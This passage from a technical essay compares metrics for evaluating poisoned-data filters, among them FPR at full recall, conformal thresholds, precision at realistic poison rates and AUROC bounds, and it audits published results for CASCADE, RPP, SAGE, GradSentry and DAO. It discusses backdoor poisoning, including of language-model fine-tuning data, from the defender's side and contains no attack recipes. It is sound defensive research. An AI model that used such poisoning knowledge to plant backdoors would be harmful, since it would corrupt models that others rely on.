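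Papers still use both versions. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and that they usually fix the TPR at 95% but sometimes at 80%. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both follow ODIN. Anyone comparing "FPR at 95% TPR" across papers has to check which class is positive in each.

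The choice also affects who can set the threshold. To set one that accepts 95% of normal examples, a defender needs only a sample of normal examples, which they may well have, but a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies, or 100% of the poisons, requires labelled anomalies or poisons.

Work on poisoned data reported the same quantity before CASCADE, without using the name. In ROC curves from Pal and colleagues, their filter reached a TPR of 1.0 at an FPR of about 0.2, which means it could catch every poison by discarding about a fifth of the clean images. Huang and colleagues instead reported the FPR at a TPR of 95% in their appendix. With the ResNet-50 encoder, their neighbour-based detectors had an FPR above 1% on only two of the attacks. These figures are not directly comparable to CASCADE's 5.79%, because Pal and colleagues used different datasets and attacks, and the detectors of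 Huang and colleagues could leave 5% of the poison undetected.

### Is one poison too few?

The obvious objection to FPR@100%TPR is that it depends on a single poison. In the previous section's example, one poison out of 1,000 raised the rate from 0% to 100%, and that poison may have been harmless. A larger set of poisons is also more likely to include one with an unusually low score.

Full recall was a stricter standard than CASCADE needed on five of the attacks. At its automatically selected threshold, CASCADE missed up to 1.8% of the poison on these attacks, or about 45 pairs in a set of 500,000, but the models trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of zero on all five. This suggests that one surviving poison is not enough to plant a backdoor, which weakens the supporters' reply that the measure is meant to capture the worst case.

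A better reply is to report the FPR at 95% and 99% TPR as well. If the three figures are 2%, 3% and 60%, the filter separates nearly all the poison, and the researcher should look at the last 1% and check whether their triggers still work. If the figures are 20%, 35% and 60%, the overlap is much broader, and a few unusual examples can't explain it. Chen and colleagues give only the 100% figure, with no spread over repeated runs. The spread would be especially useful here because this figure depends on the lowest poison score, which can change a lot between runs.

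### Is the threshold any use to a defender?

The other main objection is that the measure uses an oracle threshold. Huang and colleagues raised this objection to the 95% version, and it applies just as well at 100%.

The objection is right that a defender without labels can't tell exactly which threshold catches every poison, but FPR@100%TPR still describes how well the scores separate poisons from clean data. Any threshold on those scores that catches every poison must discard at least this share of the clean examples. A defender without labels who insists on full recall will have to set the threshold lower to be safe, and will usually discard more.

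A deployed filter's error depends on the rule that sets its threshold, and a rule that works on one attack can fail on another. Pal and colleagues' filter has a built-in threshold of 0, which requires no labels to apply. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, it caught every poison from the BadNets attack at an FPR of 0.6%. At the same threshold, it missed 6.5% of the poison from the Blended attack, and a defender looking only at the flagged images could not have told whether the filter had missed any poison.

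CASCADE also sets its own threshold in practice. Chen and colleagues report a TPR between 98.2% and 100% at that threshold for five attacks at the main poison rate, but they do not report the FPR. A defender who ran CASCADE might lose more than 5.79% of the clean data, or lose less and miss some of the poison.

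## The case for fixing the false-positive rate first

A defender can't set a threshold for full recall without labelled poisons, and nobody can collect a sample of an unknown attacker's poisons. But people can check a few hundred or a few thousand examples by hand, and that clean sample is enough to set a threshold that discards about 1% of the clean data. Supporters of this view therefore fix a low FPR that a defender could aim for and report the TPR at that FPR.

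Suppose a defender has 1,000 trusted clean examples and wants an FPR of 1%. The defender scores them with the filter and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, roughly the 99th percentile. The filter then flags every training example that scores at or above this threshold. It should flag about 1% of the clean training examples if they resemble the trusted ones. A researcher who planted the poisons can count how many were flagged and report that share as the TPR at 1% FPR, but the defender can't, because the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

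On the ROC curve, the TPR at a fixed FPR is the curve's height at that FPR, while FPR@100%TPR is the horizontal position where the curve first reaches the top.

Fixing the FPR also makes filters easier to compare. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own filter, also called RPP, with 12 earlier ones, each at its own threshold. Under the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, RPP caught 98.5% of the poison at an FPR of 5.9%, while SCALE-UP, which scores images by brightening them, caught 100% at an FPR of 19.3%. These figures don't show which filter ranks the images better, because SCALE-UP might also have caught 98.5% at a stricter threshold. Comparing both filters' TPRs at an FPR of 5% would show which is better.

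### Why only part of the ROC curve matters

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, object that AUROC weights every threshold equally, including many that nobody would use. For anti-virus software, for example, experts told them that the tolerable FPR is around 0.01% or lower. They argue that most thresholds are very different from any that a user would want, so including them can lead the user to pick the wrong detector. This is their reply to the usual defence of AUROC, that nobody knows the right threshold in advance.

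Partial AUC averages the TPR as AUROC does, but stops at a chosen FPR, α. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to α, and dividing this area by α gives the average TPR over that range. In the 14-example set, the curve has a height of 50% for FPRs up to 10% and 75% from there to 20%. With α at 20%, the normalised partial AUC is therefore

(0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.75) ÷ 0.2 = 0.625,

compared with a full AUROC of 0.875. A perfect filter still gets 1, but random scores get α ÷ 2, which is 0.1 here instead of the usual 0.5. Readers who are used to AUROC can easily misjudge a partial AUC for this reason.

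Partial AUC depends less on the exact choice of α than the TPR at a single FPR does. But the TPR at an FPR of 1% is more relevant to a defender who has decided to run the filter at that setting. Škvára and colleagues also consider a version that covers the whole curve and weights each TPR by 1 ÷ FPR. This avoids a hard cutoff, but they note that it is difficult to normalise.

A poison filter doesn't need an FPR as low as 0.01%. Its false alarms each remove one training example out of thousands or millions, which does less harm than anti-virus software interrupting somebody's work. An FPR of 1% or even 5% may be acceptable. The argument against AUROC still applies, because most of the FPR range it covers is far above 5%.

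A defender can't determine a filter's TPR from clean data. Škvára and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare anomaly detectors only if they have representative examples of the anomalies. Measures that depend on anomalies are uninformative if the anomalies used to select a detector differ from those it later faces. A filter with a TPR of 90% at 1% FPR against BadNets may have a much lower TPR against a new attack, even if its FPR stays near 1%.

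### Target and realised false-positive rates

A threshold set for an FPR of 1% won't give exactly 1% on new data. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 trusted examples, chance alone will put the actual FPR between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. In a set of 500,000 pairs with 2,500 poisons, the filter would then discard between 2,700 and 7,800 clean pairs. With 10,000 trusted examples and the threshold at the hundredth-highest score, the range narrows to between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

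Researchers can easily hide this variation by accident. If they choose the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the test set and report the TPR there, the realised FPR equals the target by construction. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), Nguyen, Raff and colleagues write that every earlier malware-detection paper they knew of had either done this or hadn't explained its method. They chose thresholds on a separate validation set instead, and found that earlier estimates of the TPR could be off by 35% or more in relative terms.

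The problem is worst at very low FPRs, because very few clean examples determine the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues used two datasets, with 100,000 and 2.8 million harmless files in their test sets. An FPR of 0.001% corresponds to one file in the first and only 28 in the second.

A threshold read off the test set's ROC curve is an oracle threshold, because finding it requires knowing which test examples are clean. A defender can't simply copy the researcher's threshold, because the scores can shift with the dataset, the model and the attack.

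To account for missed targets, Nguyen and colleagues combine the TPR and the realised FPR in one score:

score = TPR − max(realised FPR − target FPR, 0) ÷ target FPR.

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the detector exceeded it by a tenth of the target, so the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the detector exceeded it by ten times the target, so the score is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Škvára and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the total error and credit it to a 2007 paper by Scott.

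This penalty makes sense for anti-virus software but looks too harsh for most poison filters. A filter that flags nothing scores 0, far above one that catches 90% of the poison and discards 0.11% of the clean data. For poison filters, it seems better to report the target FPR, the realised FPR and the TPR separately.

### RPP and its bound

Unusually, RPP has a mathematical bound on its FPR. The filter relies on a trigger usually still forcing the attacker's class when the image is noisy. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the whole suspect dataset. RPP then adds random noise to each image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three changes to get the image's score. Poisons should have low scores, so RPP flags images that score at or below its threshold.

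To set the threshold, RPP scores a calibration set of trusted clean images. With 100 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, because 5% of 101 is 5.05 and RPP rounds up. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions among theirs. Six of these positions are at or below the threshold, so RPP flags the image with a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. For a target α and n calibration images, the probability is at most

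α + 1 ÷ (n + 1).

Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but the size of the calibration set limits how low the target false-positive rate can be. With 100 images, even the strictest threshold flags about 1% of clean data, so a target of 0.1% requires about 1,000 images.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They randomly chose between 100 and 600 of them for calibration, measured the FPR on the rest, and repeated this 300 times for each setting. They also tried five levels of class imbalance in the training data, from equal classes to a largest class 200 times the size of the smallest. These are the results for a target of 5%:

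| Calibration images | Measured FPR across the five levels | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0–5.5% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 4.1–5.3% | 5.5% |
| 400 | 4.6–5.1% | 5.3% |
| 600 | 4.0–5.0% | 5.2% |

All the measured rates are below the bound, but they look too low to be the 95th percentile of the FPR over the 300 repeats, which is how Lin and colleagues describe them. The bound holds on average over many calibration sets, so a single set can exceed it. Under the distribution used in the paper's proof, about 44% of calibration sets with 100 images should give an FPR above 6.0%, and the 95th percentile should be about 10%. The figures in the table look more like averages. A defender calibrates only once, so the 95th percentile is the safer number to plan for. It should fall to about 6.7% with 600 images.

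The main experiments, which used the same 5% target and 100 calibration images, raise a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10 with equal classes, the FPR was above 6.0% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for one. With unequal classes, it reached 24.9%. These figures are averages over several runs, so a few unlucky calibration sets are unlikely to explain them.

A more likely explanation is that the calibration images differed from the clean training images. In the test of the bound, all the images came from the same pool of 1,000. In normal use, RPP scores images that the preliminary model trained on and compares them with calibration images that the model never saw. Models are often more confident and stable on their own training images, so clean training images would get low scores and RPP would flag too many of them. Lin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so this is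 a guess. If it is right, adding the trusted images to the preliminary model's training set should help. The FPR still reached 23.0% when the class proportions of the calibration set matched those of the training data.

Even when the FPR is close to the target, the filter can miss most of the poison. With the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest, RPP had an FPR of 6.2% against an attack called Adaptive-Patch but caught only 42.8% of the poison.

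### Can a defender guarantee recall instead?

Lin and colleagues also claim a recall guarantee, that RPP will flag any poison whose trigger is larger than a certain size. A defender can't calculate this size without knowing the trigger and the attacker's target class. The proof also appears to establish the converse instead, that a poison with a low enough score must have a trigger of at least that size. A poison with a trigger that large could still have a high score.

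CASCADE takes a different approach and calibrates on the 100 suspected poisons from its first stage, which serve as references. For each reference caption, CASCADE measures how much it differs from the other 99, using one minus the average cosine similarity. It then measures how much a new caption differs from all 100. Chen and colleagues convert the result into a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + the number of references that differ at least as much as the new caption) ÷ 101.

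A low p-value means the new caption is more unusual than nearly all the references, so it probably isn't a poison. CASCADE clears the pair if p is at most ε and flags it otherwise. With ε at 0.05, it clears a pair only if at most four of the 100 references differ as much as the new caption does.

If the new pair is a poison from the same source as the references, its rank among the 101 captions is random, so the chance of clearing it is 5/101, or just under 5%. A dataset the size of CC3M with a poison rate of 0.5% contains about 16,500 poisons, of which up to about 825 could be missed. Huang and colleagues needed about 230 to plant a backdoor, so a guarantee of 95% recall may not be enough to stop an attack.

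The 825 is also an average. CASCADE compares every caption with the same 100 references, so an unlucky set can let through many poisons at once. By roughly the same calculation as for RPP, about one set in 20 would miss more than 9% of the poison, or nearly 1,500 pairs. CASCADE missed much less in tests, at most 1.8% on five attacks, but Chen and colleagues don't state the ε they used, so readers can't compare these results with the guarantee.

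A defender could ask for a smaller ε, but 100 references don't allow much improvement. A caption that differs more than every reference still has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099, so if ε is lower than that, the second stage clears nothing. To guarantee that it misses no more than 0.1% of the poison and still clear some pairs, CASCADE would need at least 999 references. The dataset might not contain that many poisons, and a larger reference set also includes more clean pairs. When Chen and colleagues used 400 references instead of 100, the share of references that were poisons fell to between 81% and 92%. No number of references can guarantee full recall, because ε would have to be zero.

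The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new poison's score and the references' scores is equally likely. This would be true if CASCADE drew its references at random from all the poisons. Instead, it picks the pairs with the largest mismatch between image and caption, so any poison that reaches the second stage has a smaller mismatch than the references. These less obvious poisons might have less typical captions, such as ones that mention the target only in passing. If so, CASCADE would clear more than 5% of them.

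Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top 100 aren't independent random draws, but argue that treating them as such is a reasonable approximation because nearly all the references are poisons. But the references can all be poisons and still be unrepresentative. If an attacker uses two very different sets of captions and all 100 references come from one of them, the second stage could clear most of the other set. In a related test, Chen and colleagues planted poisons for three targets at once (banana, airplane and volcano), and AUROC was at least 0.982 for every attack. This is encouraging, but AUROC doesn't show how many poisons have p-values below ε.

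Clean pairs among the references are more likely to increase the FPR than to reduce recall. Because their captions differ from the poisoned ones, these pairs raise the p-values of poisons, which makes CASCADE less likely to clear poisons. They also make other clean pairs harder to clear. Against the WaNet attack, eight of the 100 references were clean. With ε at 0.05, a clean caption would typically have to be more unusual than at least four of those eight before CASCADE cleared it. The guarantee does not limit these false positives, but a defender with some trusted clean pairs could measure the FPR by running them through the filter.

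## The case for precision and counts at realistic poison rates

The TPR depends only on the poisons and the FPR only on the clean examples, while AUROC compares one poison with one clean example at a time. None of these metrics reflects how rare the poisons are, so none can show what share of the flagged examples are poison. Supporters of precision want evaluations to report that share first, or the counts behind it, calculated at a poison rate that a defender might realistically face.

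The argument comes from intrusion detection, where software monitors a computer system and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both with an FPR of 1 in 1,000 also raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the FPR has to fall to 1 in 100,000, or one false alarm a day. The TPR matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% at this lower FPR, the share of real alarms falls only from 66% to 58%.

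The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. He concluded that researchers should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect rather than the number of possible false alarms. For a poison filter, that means dividing the number of discarded clean examples by the number of poisons instead of by the size of the clean pool.

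Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, brought the argument to machine learning. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. In their example, a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and there is one attack for every 100 harmless cases. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. For rare events, they recommend reporting precision and recall and discussing how much work the false positives create. They still consider AUROC useful for comparing detectors, preferably computed only up to a tolerable FPR.

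### Calculating precision

Suppose a share π of N training examples is poisoned. The filter flags π × TPR × N poisons and (1 − π) × FPR × N clean examples. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here is the same filter, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1%, at four poison rates:

| Poison rate | Clean examples flagged per poison | Precision | FPR needed for 50% precision |
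|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 92% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 250 in 100 million | 4,000 | 0.025% | 0.00025% |

When poisons are rare, a filter that catches all of them needs a false positive rate about as low as the poison rate for even half of the examples it flags to be poisoned.

By the same formula, CASCADE's average FPR@100%TPR of 5.79%, at a poison rate of 0.5%, corresponds to a precision of about 8%. At a poison rate of 0.01%, which was enough to implant a backdoor in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the same FPR would give a precision of 0.17%.

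That second figure is correct only if the FPR doesn't change with the poison rate, and it may well change, because many filters compare examples with each other. Testing at the realistic rate would avoid this assumption, but a set of 50,000 images with a poison rate of 0.01% contains only five poisons, far too few to measure a TPR. Researchers therefore plant more poison than a defender would expect to find, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice.

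Arp and colleagues warn about this and suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the filter's flags and the true labels. The MCC doesn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the poison rate. For the filter in the table, it is 0.95 at a poison rate of 10% and 0.10 at 0.01%. It is better to report the TPR and FPR, or the counts used to calculate them, so that readers can work out the precision at whatever poison rate they expect.

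### When low precision matters

Low precision is the biggest problem when a person has to check every flagged example. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) calculates the workload for a network that receives about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

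At the same pace, a reviewer using the filter from the table would need about eight hours to find each poison at a poison rate of 0.01%. With 250 poisons among 100 million documents, it would take about 330 hours per poison, or 83,000 hours in total. The reviewer might not stay attentive for that long. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of people running power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

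If the filter deletes examples automatically, nobody has to look at them, and low precision may not matter. In the last row of the table, the filter deletes a million clean documents to remove 250 poisons, but the developer still has 99% of the corpus. If documents are plentiful, this may be a good trade.

A developer with only a few thousand examples may not be able to replace the clean ones a filter deletes, and precision is a poor measure of this loss. Suppose a filter with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 5% runs on 5,000 examples. If 10% are poisoned, it deletes 225 clean examples and has a precision of 69%. If only 0.5% are poisoned, it deletes 249 clean examples and has a precision of 9%. The developer loses almost the same amount of clean data in both cases, so it is more useful to know how many clean examples the filter deletes and how many are left.

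### What the counts show for SAGE

The filter in *SAGE*, published in October 2026, needs a small set of expert-verified images, some clean and some poisoned. It compares every other image with this set and removes the image if the similarity-weighted vote for "poisoned" reaches one half. The default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons in total.

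One experiment varied how the defender chooses the verified clean images. When these represented every class equally, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images from the training data. When the defender picked them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200, even in cases where it caught fewer poisons. A likely reason is that a random sample can miss a class entirely, leaving that class's clean images with no close match in the verified set. With 20 random picks, each of the ten classes has a 12% chance of being left out.

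Both ranges almost certainly refer to CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't name the dataset beside them, but they cover the same three attacks, two of which it tested only on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons among that dataset's 50,000 images, the FPR is about 0.4% when classes are balanced and 3% to 4.4% when they aren't. If SAGE catches nearly all the poisons, its precision is about 70% with balanced classes and at most about 25% without.

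The lower range doesn't agree with the paper's main results. For the same three attacks, also with balanced classes, the reported totals imply that SAGE removed between 347 and 506 clean images, for a precision of 49% to 59%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though some of it might come from the number of verified poisons, which varied in the first experiment. Balanced classes look much better than random picks on either set of figures.

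Counts also show differences between filters that don't appear in the attack success rate (ASR). Against one version of an attack called Gradient Matching, SAGE and EPIC both reduced the ASR to 5%. SAGE removed 897 images on average, while EPIC removed 20,174, about 40% of the dataset. Only about 60 of the images EPIC removed were poisons.

The paper's "false-positive rate among removed examples" is the share of removed images that were clean, or one minus precision, and is easy to confuse with the usual FPR. For SAGE on CIFAR-10, it was between 35% and 51%, while the usual FPR was about 1% or less. Such confusion is common in security research. Erbacher found papers that use "false alarm rate" for the FPR, for one minus precision, and even for the share of attacks missed.

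### When there is no poison to find

A defender usually doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the data. If nobody has, recall is undefined, and precision is zero whether the filter removes one example or half the dataset. The number or share of clean examples removed still distinguishes these two cases.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) ran this test on a filter for language-model fine-tuning data. For each training example, GradSentry calculates the gradient, which describes how the example would change the model's output layer, and measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over different directions. The theory is that a poison's gradient is spread more evenly because the poison has to teach the model both the normal task and the backdoor. The filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of these evenness scores and puts the threshold in the valley between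 them. If it finds no clear valley, as might happen with clean data, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

The table gives the percentage of examples that GradSentry and two rival filters wrongly removed from four question-answering datasets with no poison:

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.55 | 47.54 | 10.64 |
| FreebaseQA | 33.84 | 4.30 | 0.06 |
| CoQA | 43.24 | 22.36 | 0.06 |
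| NQ | 8.84 | 8.34 | 0.58 |
| Average | 26.62 | 20.63 | 2.83 |

GradSentry kept 97.17% of the clean examples on average, but the rate varied widely between datasets. Given the sizes of the training sets, it removed about 362 of 3,401 examples from WebQA and about 35 of 15,000 from the other three combined.

WebQA was also the hardest dataset for GradSentry when it contained poison. At a 10% poison rate, the filter caught every poison, but its precision was only 54% to 58%. This implies an FPR of 8% to 10%, close to the 10.6% in the clean-only test, so here a reader could have predicted the clean-only result fairly well from the poisoned one.

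For GraCeFul, that prediction would have failed badly. Its recall on the poisoned WebQA data was about 89%, and the reported scores imply a precision of 100%, meaning it removed no clean examples. But when WebQA contained no poison, it removed nearly half of the examples. GraCeFul sorts examples into clusters, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that such filters may treat one cluster as abnormal even when all the data are clean. So perfect precision on poisoned data doesn't show that a filter is safe to run on data that may be clean.

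### Precision-recall curves and their area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. Random scores would give a roughly flat line at the poison rate.

The usual way to estimate the area under this curve (AUPRC) is to note the precision each time the threshold reaches another poison, then take the average. For the 14-example set from the first section, this gives

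(1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50) ÷ 4 = 0.8125.

Replacing each clean example with 100 copies leaves AUROC unchanged, as the second section showed, but lowers the last two precisions to about 3% and 1%, and AUPRC to 0.51. Many researchers conclude from results like this that AUPRC is the better measure when one class is rare.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this doesn't follow. They set the threshold at each positive example (here, each poison) in turn and compare what the two areas average. AUROC is one minus the average FPR at these thresholds. AUPRC also subtracts an average from one, but each FPR is first divided by the share of all examples flagged at that threshold. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there count for more in AUPRC.

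They then consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a poison with the clean example just above it. The 14-example set has two places to do this:

| Change | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR@100%TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.813 | 40% |
| Swap the poison at 80 with the clean example at 85 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 40% |
| Swap the poison at 35 with the clean example at 50 | 0.900 | 0.830 | 30% |

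Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount. The first raises AUPRC three and a half times as much as the second, but only the second reduces the number of clean examples that must be flagged to catch every poison. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC over AUPRC when missed positives are especially harmful, and AUPRC when false positives are the more harmful error and fairness between groups isn't a concern. AUROC thus suits a defender who worries about a few surviving poisons, however rare the poisons are. A defender who can review only the 100 most suspicious examples is closer to the case for AUPRC.

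They also show that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. When they used AUPRC to choose among random changes to the ranking, the ranking improved for the first group and got worse for the second. Using AUROC improved it for both. The experiments weren't about poisoning, but a researcher who uses AUPRC to tune a filter on data from several sources might improve it on a heavily poisoned source and neglect one with only a few poisons.

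These objections don't apply to the precision-recall curve itself. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare classes, but the source those papers cited most often recommends only the curve, not the area under it. A defender can read the precision at full recall from the curve, but only for the poison rate in the test. To redraw the curve for a different rate, a researcher can apply the precision formula to the ROC curve, again assuming that the TPR and FPR stay the same.

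## How far AUROC and the false-positive rate at full recall can disagree

When no scores tie, one minus AUROC is the average share of clean examples that outrank a poison, and FPR@100%TPR is the largest such share. In the 14-example set from the first section, the shares for the four poisons are 0%, 0%, 10% and 40%, so the average is 12.5% and the largest is 40%.

The maximum of a list is never smaller than its average, and with 100 poisons it is at most 100 times the average.

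### The two bounds

Let f be FPR@100%TPR written as a fraction. The lowest-scoring poison outranks a share 1 − f of the clean examples, and every other poison outranks at least that share because it scores at least as high. AUROC is the average of these shares over all the poisons, so it can't be below 1 − f.

AUROC is highest when the other M − 1 poisons outrank all the clean data. The average is then ((M − 1) + (1 − f)) ÷ M, which simplifies to 1 − f/M. Ignoring ties, therefore,

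1 − f ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f/M.

For the 14 examples, f is 0.4 and M is 4, so AUROC must be between 0.6 and 0.9. If there is only one poison, the two bounds are equal and AUROC is exactly 1 − f.

Rearranging the bounds shows that f ÷ (1 − AUROC) is always between 1 and M. This ratio, which is 3.2 for the 14 examples, compares the lowest-ranked poison with the average one. A ratio near 1 means all the poisons rank about equally low, while a very large one means a few rank far below the rest.

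The lower bound is a special case of a more general result in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025), which gives the range of AUROCs compatible with a single operating point. If we know only that the ROC curve passes through that point and never falls, the lowest possible AUROC is TPR × (1 − FPR) and the highest is 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR). In the paper's example, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 25%, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95.

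At a TPR of 100%, these limits become 1 − f and 1. Knowing the number of poisons, M, tightens the upper limit slightly. The ROC curve rises in steps of 1/M, so it stays at or below (M − 1)/M until the false-positive rate reaches f. The area under it is therefore at most 1 − f/M.

The lower bound AUROC ≥ 1 − f still holds when scores tie. Suppose the lowest-scoring poison ties with a share t of the clean examples. These all count as false positives in f, so the poison still scores strictly higher than a share 1 − f of the clean examples. AUROC counts each tie as half a win, so the poison's contribution is 1 − f + t/2.

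Ties can raise the upper bound to 1 − f/(2M). If a yes-or-no filter flags 99 of 100 poisons and no clean examples, the missed poison ties with every clean example, so f is 100%. AUROC is 0.995, because each of those ties counts as half a win. Without ties, the upper bound at the same f would be 0.99.

### Two filters in opposite orders

Suppose two filters each score 1,000 clean examples and 100 poisons. The first ranks 99 poisons above all the clean examples and the remaining poison above only half of them. The second ranks every poison above exactly 950 of the clean examples.

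| | One straggler | All poisons alike |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| FPR@100%TPR | 50% | 5% |
| f ÷ (1 − AUROC) | 100 | 1 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 99% | 0% |

The first filter has the better AUROC, and the second has the better FPR@100%TPR. Both are as extreme as possible with 100 poisons, since the first is at the upper bound and the second is at the lower one.

The TPR at a low FPR agrees with AUROC here. The second filter ranks 50 clean examples above every poison, so a defender who will discard only 10 clean examples catches no poison. But AUROC and the TPR at a low FPR can also disagree. Škvára and colleagues give an example in which two ROC curves cross, and the detector with the larger area has a lower TPR at low FPRs.

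AUROC is guaranteed to rank two filters in the same order as FPR@100%TPR only if one filter's AUROC is more than M times further from 1 than the other's, where M is the number of poisons. With 100 poisons, a filter with an AUROC of 0.95 must have a higher FPR@100%TPR than one with an AUROC above 0.9995, but not necessarily than one with an AUROC of 0.995.

### The same reversal in published results

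Chen and colleagues report AUROC and the false-positive rate at full recall for five filters on nine attacks. The table compares CLIPScore and DAO, two of the filters they tested against their own. The last column gives 1 − f for DAO, the lowest AUROC possible when its false-positive rate at full recall is f.

| Attack | CLIPScore AUROC | CLIPScore FPR@100%TPR | DAO AUROC | DAO FPR@100%TPR | Lowest possible DAO AUROC |
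|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9964 | 34.11% | 0.9527 | 2.06% | 0.9794 |
| Blended | 0.9948 | 29.11% | 0.8450 | 3.33% | 0.9667 |
| Trojan | 0.9967 | 32.69% | 0.9676 | 5.49% | 0.9451 |
| ISSBA | 0.9953 | 55.86% | 0.9422 | 8.14% | 0.9186 |
| LC | 0.7864 | 40.26% | 0.8274 | 18.94% | 0.8106 |
| WaNet | 0.9936 | 49.01% | 0.9559 | 7.32% | 0.9268 |
| mmPoison | 0.9915 | 55.14% | 0.9710 | 11.13% | 0.8887 |
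| BadCLIP | 0.9010 | 64.77% | 0.9424 | 8.68% | 0.9132 |
| SIG | 0.9965 | 51.60% | 0.9606 | 5.59% | 0.9441 |
| Average | 0.9614 | 45.84% | 0.9294 | 7.85% | 0.9215 |

CLIPScore has a higher AUROC than DAO on seven of the nine attacks and on average, but DAO has the lower FPR@100%TPR on all nine. CLIPScore would therefore rank above DAO in a paper that reported only AUROC, and far below it in one that reported only FPR@100%TPR.

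CLIPScore's results for BadNets resemble those of the filter with one straggler. On average, only 0.36% of the clean pairs outrank a poison, but 34.11% outrank the lowest-ranked poison, about 95 times as many. At most about 1.1% of the poisons can rank that low, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 0.36%.

DAO is closer to the filter that treats all poisons alike. On the Trojan attack, 3.24% of clean pairs outrank the average poison and 5.49% outrank the lowest, a ratio of only 1.7.

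### Checking published tables

On BadNets and Blended, DAO's AUROC is below the lowest possible value in the last column by about 0.027 and 0.122, gaps much too large to come from rounding. Averaging over repeated runs can't explain them either, because the bound holds in each run and therefore also for the averages. An AUROC estimated from a random sample of pairs, as in *Evaluating user reputation in online rating systems* (2015), could fall below the bound by chance, but with 10,000 pairs the standard error would be only about 0.002.

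In both pairs, either at least one figure is wrong or the two figures come from different scores or data. The other 43 pairs in the full table pass the check, including all nine for CASCADE. DAO's averages also pass, so a reader who saw only the averages would not notice a problem.

The inconsistency affects the comparison with CASCADE on BadNets, where CASCADE's FPR@100%TPR of 3.54% appears worse than DAO's 2.06%. If DAO's AUROC of 0.9527 is correct, its false-positive rate must be at least 4.73%, and CASCADE's rate is better. If the 2.06% is correct, DAO's AUROC must be at least 0.9794, but it is still below CASCADE's 0.9999 unless it is well above that minimum.

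The reversal between CLIPScore and DAO doesn't depend on these two attacks. Even if DAO's FPR@100%TPR were 100% on both, its average FPR@100%TPR would be 29.5%, below CLIPScore's 45.84%. And even if DAO's AUROC were perfect on both, its average AUROC would be about 0.952, still below CLIPScore's 0.9614. This assumes that DAO's figures for the other seven attacks are correct.

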